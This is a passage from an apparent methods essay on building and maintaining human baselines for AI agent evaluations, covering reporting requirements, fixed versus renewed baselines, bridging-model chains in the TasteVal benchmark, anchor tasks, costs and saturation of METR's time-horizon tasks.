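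Pairing requires both sides to attempt every task. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight *TasteVal* tasks, so Jaffe and Sherburn also scored everyone on the remaining seven. This changed Opus 5.5's efficiency only from 2.30 to 2.25. If an agent refuses many tasks, the evaluator should report the refusals separately, because an employer would still need that work done.

Evaluators need a larger sample of assisted people than of unaided ones, because assisted people differ in their skill with AI as well as in their knowledge of the field. If skill with AI adds an independent standard deviation of 10 points to the original 15, the combined standard deviation is about 18, and the evaluator needs about 44% more people for the same precision. Testing candidates' AI skills beforehand and analysing strong and weak users separately would recover some of the lost precision.

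People who use the same AI tool can make the same mistakes. In Ma and colleagues' study, most of the models that participants built with one agent had the same basic fault, and fifty more participants using that agent would probably have repeated it. Adding baseliners makes the estimate for one tool more precise, but a claim about assisted specialists in general also requires testing people who use other common tools.

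### What a report must state

Few published baselines include enough detail for a reader to check any of this. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined reports for 101 benchmarks that test AI models on images and text. Of these, 49 had a human baseline, but only one stated how much time the people had. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers describe how they got people to perform at their best and how the human test differed from the AI's. It also recommends that developers without a human baseline explain why and offer another comparison.

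For a claim that an agent matches or beats people, a report should state at least:

- how many people took part, how the evaluator recruited and paid them, and their experience with the field, the project and AI
- which tools they could use, with versions and dates, and what the logs show they actually used
- the instructions, practice, time and money that each side had, and any differences between them
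- how many attempts each side started, how many failed, and which ones the evaluator excluded and why
- the rule for combining attempts on each side
- who graded the work, whether they knew its source and how often they agreed
- every score on every task, or at least the average difference on shared tasks, with an interval and the kinds of variation that it covers
- the group of people to which the claim applies, even if that is only the two who took the test

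## Keeping the baseline valid as tools improve

Even a full report of this kind covers only one comparison at one date. To repeat it a year later with a newer agent, the evaluator can reuse the old human scores or recruit people who have the latest tools. Reusing the old scores makes agents' improvement easy to see, but those scores come from a way of working that professionals gradually abandon. Recruiting again keeps the comparison current, though an agent can then improve a great deal without gaining on the human scores, because better tools can raise those too.

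Suppose the company in the billing example tests the newest agent every year until 2028. The fixed baseline is a programmer with the tools of 2026, and the renewed baseline is a similar programmer with each year's usual tools. The scores are invented.

| Year | Agent | Fixed baseline | Renewed baseline | Agent's lead over the fixed baseline | Agent's lead over the renewed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
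| 2026 | 60 | 65 | 65 | −5 | −5 |
| 2027 | 75 | 65 | 80 | +10 | −5 |
| 2028 | 86 | 65 | 90 | +21 | −4 |

Against the fixed baseline, the agent goes from 5 points behind to 21 points ahead, which shows a forecaster its full 26-point improvement. But the company shouldn't use that lead to decide about staffing in 2028, because its programmers now score 90. Someone who saw only the renewed baseline might think that agents had stalled, because the gap there changes by the agent's gain minus the people's gain, here 26 − 25, or one point.

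Even the one point could easily be noise. If each year's human average has a standard error of 4 points, the difference between two years' averages has a standard error of about 5.7. A fixed baseline adds no new noise, since any error in it shifts every year's comparison by the same amount.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous forum author, tested how much errors in METR's human completion times matter. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people changed the time horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This supports METR's defence of its trend and suggests that even a flawed fixed baseline can show how fast agents improve. The doubling time might change more if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, but the analysis couldn't test this. Letting people use AI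 only on the newer, longer tasks would have a similar effect.

The evaluator should publish both baselines if the budget allows. The fixed one has to be good from the start, since it may be impossible to repeat later. The evaluator should keep the participants' work as well as their scores. If new graders take over in 2028, they can mark the 2026 work alongside the new work without knowing which is which.

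### Dating a baseline by its tools

To put human experts on the same timeline as AI models, Jaffe and Sherburn assigned the experts the release date of Opus 4.8, the model that wrote their code in TasteVal. This is sensible because experts with a weaker coder would probably have got less out of each hour of chip time. But the experts could not use AI to design or interpret experiments, so we can learn little from the date about the judgment that TasteVal measures. The date would matter more for an assisted specialist, whose tools do part of the work being scored.

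A year alone, as in OpenAI's "2024 baseline", is a rather coarse label when new models appear every few months. The label should give the model, its version, the scaffold and the month of the sessions.

Without such labels, two results in the same unit can look comparable when they aren't. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which analyzes a different set of tasks from METR's, also reports time horizons in human hours. But its hours are a language model's estimates of how long a median AI researcher would take without AI, whereas METR mostly timed experienced contractors, some of whom could use AI. According to the analysis, these differences could shift the horizons.

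A baseline can also become invalid because the task changes. Jaffe and Sherburn made "messy" versions of four TasteVal tasks by withholding the scoring function and the data for checking progress. Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts had done only the clean versions and would probably have done worse on the messy ones too, so 0.54 is a lower bound on the model's efficiency relative to people working under the same conditions.

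### Linking results through shared references

An evaluator who can't afford new human sessions for every agent can compare the agent with an older model whose performance relative to people is already known. TasteVal does this with three references, listed here by date: GPT-4, the human experts and Opus 5.0.

A single reference works only for models near its own level. A model that never reaches the score of the experts' first submission gets the same efficiency however bad it is. If a model passes the experts' best score, its efficiency depends on how quickly it got there, not on what it achieves afterwards. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare each model with the reference closest to it in release date, then convert the result into units of the human experts.

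The conversion needs bridging models, which are models that the evaluators can measure against both of two neighbouring references. Suppose a new agent is 2 times as efficient as Opus 5.0, and a bridging model is 0.9 times as efficient as the experts but only 0.6 times as efficient as Opus 5.0. Then:

Opus 5.0 relative to the experts = 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5

New agent relative to the experts = 2 × 1.5 = 3

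For an old model, the conversion goes the other way. If a bridging model is 2.4 times as efficient as GPT-4 and 0.08 times as efficient as the experts, the experts are 30 times as efficient as GPT-4. An old model that is twice as efficient as GPT-4 is then about 0.07 times (2/30) as efficient as the experts.

The result depends somewhat on the bridging model. If a second one is 1.1 times as efficient as the experts and 0.5 times as efficient as Opus 5.0, the ratio of Opus 5.0's efficiency to the experts' is 2.2, and the new agent's efficiency rises from 3 to 4.4. Jaffe and Sherburn take the geometric mean of the ratios from the different bridging models, which here is about 1.8 and gives the new agent an efficiency of about 3.6. They do this separately for each task because the ratio between two references varies up to ninefold across tasks. They also have to assume that the ratio is the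 same at high and low scores.

Errors multiply when an evaluator adds more links. Suppose each ratio could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

| Links between the agent and the people | Typical error if the links' errors are independent | Error if all are wrong in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Factor of 1.5 | Factor of 1.5 |
| 2 | Factor of 1.8 | Factor of 2.3 |
| 4 | Factor of 2.3 | Factor of 5.1 |

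The experts are in the middle of TasteVal's chain, so no model is currently more than one link away from them. That will change as evaluators add references for stronger models. Jaffe and Sherburn's confidence intervals include the uncertainty in the ratios but treat the choice of references and bridging models as fixed. When they varied those choices, their estimate of the doubling time for efficiency since December 2025 stayed at roughly two and a half to three months. They are more confident in the trend than in any one model's figure, which is appropriate for a linked scale.

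With the chain, old scores don't change when new models arrive, but "3 times the experts" will always refer to the same experts, with the same coder. Evaluators who want to know how agents compare with people in 2028 will have to test people that year.

### Repeating a set of anchor tasks

The evaluator keeps anchor tasks unchanged and gives them to new people with new tools in each round. Apart from chance, any change in the human score then comes from the people or their tools. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a forum post, proposes repeating a set of such tasks for every important new model. It estimates that a round of 50 tasks, each taking an assisted engineer an hour, would cost around $10,000, which implies $200 an hour. Using two or three engineers per task, as the post suggests, would raise the cost to between $20,000 and $30,000. Experts in a valuable field such as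 AI research might cost ten times as much.

The post would compare each assisted time with an estimate of how long an unaided person would have needed in 2022, such as 80 hours for a basic JavaScript interpreter. Nobody can now check that estimate, but comparisons between rounds don't depend on it. If assisted engineers need two hours in one round and one hour in the next, they have become twice as fast, whether the unaided time was 80 hours or 40.

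The post also stresses rotating engineers between tasks and models. Someone who repeats a task will remember the solution, and someone who always gets the newest model will make that model look better or worse than it is. Recruiting new people prevents them from remembering solutions but makes the results noisier, so the evaluator should use the same recruitment rules and work sample each time.

Measuring time has become harder. Becker and colleagues found that their time records were unreliable for developers who ran several AI agents at once. If someone works on four tasks in parallel and finishes them all after two hours, each task took two hours by the clock but an average of only half an hour of the person's time. Evaluators can allow only one task at a time, or record active working time as METR did in its pilot with Fable 5.

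Baseliners who use AI tools also send the tasks to an AI company's servers, and the tasks could then end up in training data. METR runs its private tasks only with providers that don't retain the data, and the same rule should apply to the baseliners' tools.

Eventually agents and assisted people both get nearly everything right, and the evaluator has to replace some of the tasks. Keeping the rest connects the old results to the new ones. When METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, it raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The long-run doubling time of agents' horizons stayed at 196 days. This is reassuring, but some of the agreement arose because METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the three earliest points in both trends.

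A deeper limitation of anchor tasks is that people change what they work on. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* shows that uplift on old tasks, on new tasks and in the value of the work can differ substantially. AI might, for example, make a programmer 1.25 times as fast at maintaining code and 10 times as fast at building prototypes.

| | Hours maintaining code | Hours building prototypes | Time without AI divided by time with AI |
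|---|---|---|---|
| Working week before AI | 36 | 4 | 1.4 |
| Working week with AI | 20 | 20 | 5.6 |

The first row gives the speedup on the work the programmer used to do, and the second gives the speedup on the work they do now. Anchor tasks from before AI would show the smaller figure. The larger figure exaggerates the benefit, because the programmer would never have spent 200 hours building those prototypes by hand. An evaluator could add a few tasks from current work in each round and report those results separately.

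### Comparing one generation of assisted people with the next

The forum post that traced how human-AI teams lost their advantage in chess also proposes a comparison that doesn't require unaided people. Evaluators would give the same tasks to two similar groups, one using the current generation of models and the other using the next. The difference in their results would show how much the new generation helps people in practice. This approach avoids both the shortage of volunteers willing to work without AI and the problem of lost skill.

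The proposal includes a second comparison, between a model alone and a person using that model. The evaluator divides the model's score by the assisted person's score and tracks the ratio over time, as in this invented example.

| Generation | Model alone | Person with the model | Model's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 60 | 50% |
| Second | 54 | 72 | 75% |
| Third | 76 | 80 | 95% |

Between the first two generations, people gained 12 points and the model gained 24. If the share keeps rising towards 100%, people are adding less to the score, which is evidence of how close that kind of work is to full automation. A renewed baseline alone doesn't show this, because the tools people use may differ from the agent being evaluated.

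The share is easy to misread, however. It depends on where the scale starts. If the evaluator had given everyone 20 points for submitting a file, the first generation's share would be 50/80, or 63%, with no change in what anyone could do. The share also reaches 100% when the tasks are so easy that everybody gets full marks, or when people accept whatever the model produces, even though people with better training might have improved it.

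The post favours tasks that a person and an AI can solve together but that are hard for the AI alone. These leave room to see what people contribute, but they exclude work that AI can already do by itself, so the average share would understate how much of a profession's work can be automated. Even a share of 100% on test tasks would not show that AI could do a whole job.

Comparing successive generations also doesn't measure the total effect of AI. An evaluator could estimate it by multiplying the speedups from each step, so that 1.8 and 1.5 give 2.7, but the errors multiply too, as they do in TasteVal's chain.

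The proposal reports no such experiment. Its chart of progress towards full automation is only an illustration, and none of the benchmarks it suggested had published scores for people working with AI. METR has since made the first comparison, on one task in its pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6. This comparison shows that the design is workable, but establishing a trend would require several generations of models and many more tasks.

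### When to stop using people as the reference

Once agents beat people at every budget, a human baseline can no longer show which agent is better or by how much. TasteVal is close to this point. On the four tasks for which Jaffe and Sherburn plotted scores against spending, Opus 5.5 consistently did better than the experts for less money, so its expenditure horizon was undefined within the budgets they observed. They also saw no clear evidence that longer runs would put the experts ahead. This is a good reason to stop recruiting experts to design experiments without AI for those tasks, but not yet to give up on assisted specialists, who might still be ahead.

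Evaluators can then use earlier models as references, as METR did when it placed Claude Mythos 5.2 above Fable 5.1. They can also combine many benchmarks into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical method for doing this, which is useful because most benchmarks become too easy or start out too hard to track progress for long. Jaffe and Sherburn rejected a scale of this general type for TasteVal. Its units don't correspond to computing power, and in its standard form every model's score changes whenever new data arrives. Neither earlier models nor a combined scale can show whether an employer should replace a person, so a decision about staff still needs a human baseline.

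Cost is the other reason to stop. Paying three people $100 an hour each to attempt each of 50 tasks costs $15,000 if the tasks take one hour, $240,000 if they take 16 hours and $2.4 million if they take a month (160 hours). If half the attempts fail, each successful one costs twice as much. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* says that GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, shocked many academics in 2024 by costing $100,000. At TasteVal's average of $9,123 per human attempt, two attempts at each of its eight tasks would cost about $146,000.

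METR's tasks show how quickly agents can become too capable for a set of human-timed tasks to measure. Most tasks in the original time-horizon study took people eight hours or less. METR released a larger collection in January 2026, and its *Progress Report* (2026) for that winter already called the collection nearly saturated. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

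That warning applied to the January collection. METR published new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Longer tasks leave more room to measure strong agents, but estimates of how long people would take are weaker evidence than measured times.

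A contribution to the online discussion *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the time horizon in its original form will eventually not be worth maintaining, partly because most work that takes people over 16 hours isn't self-contained. It suggests training AI judges to estimate how long tasks take, or using records of ordinary work. AI judges would be much cheaper, but evaluators can check them only on tasks that people have done, and METR's NanoGPT study showed how far off such estimates can be.

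Agents may still fall short of people on tasks that depend on judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its researchers score the results. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful, although METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The human reference here is an expert's opinion of what is good enough, which avoids the expense of having someone spend weeks doing the task. Experts may become stricter as they see better work, and having them regrade a few of last year's submissions would show whether they have.
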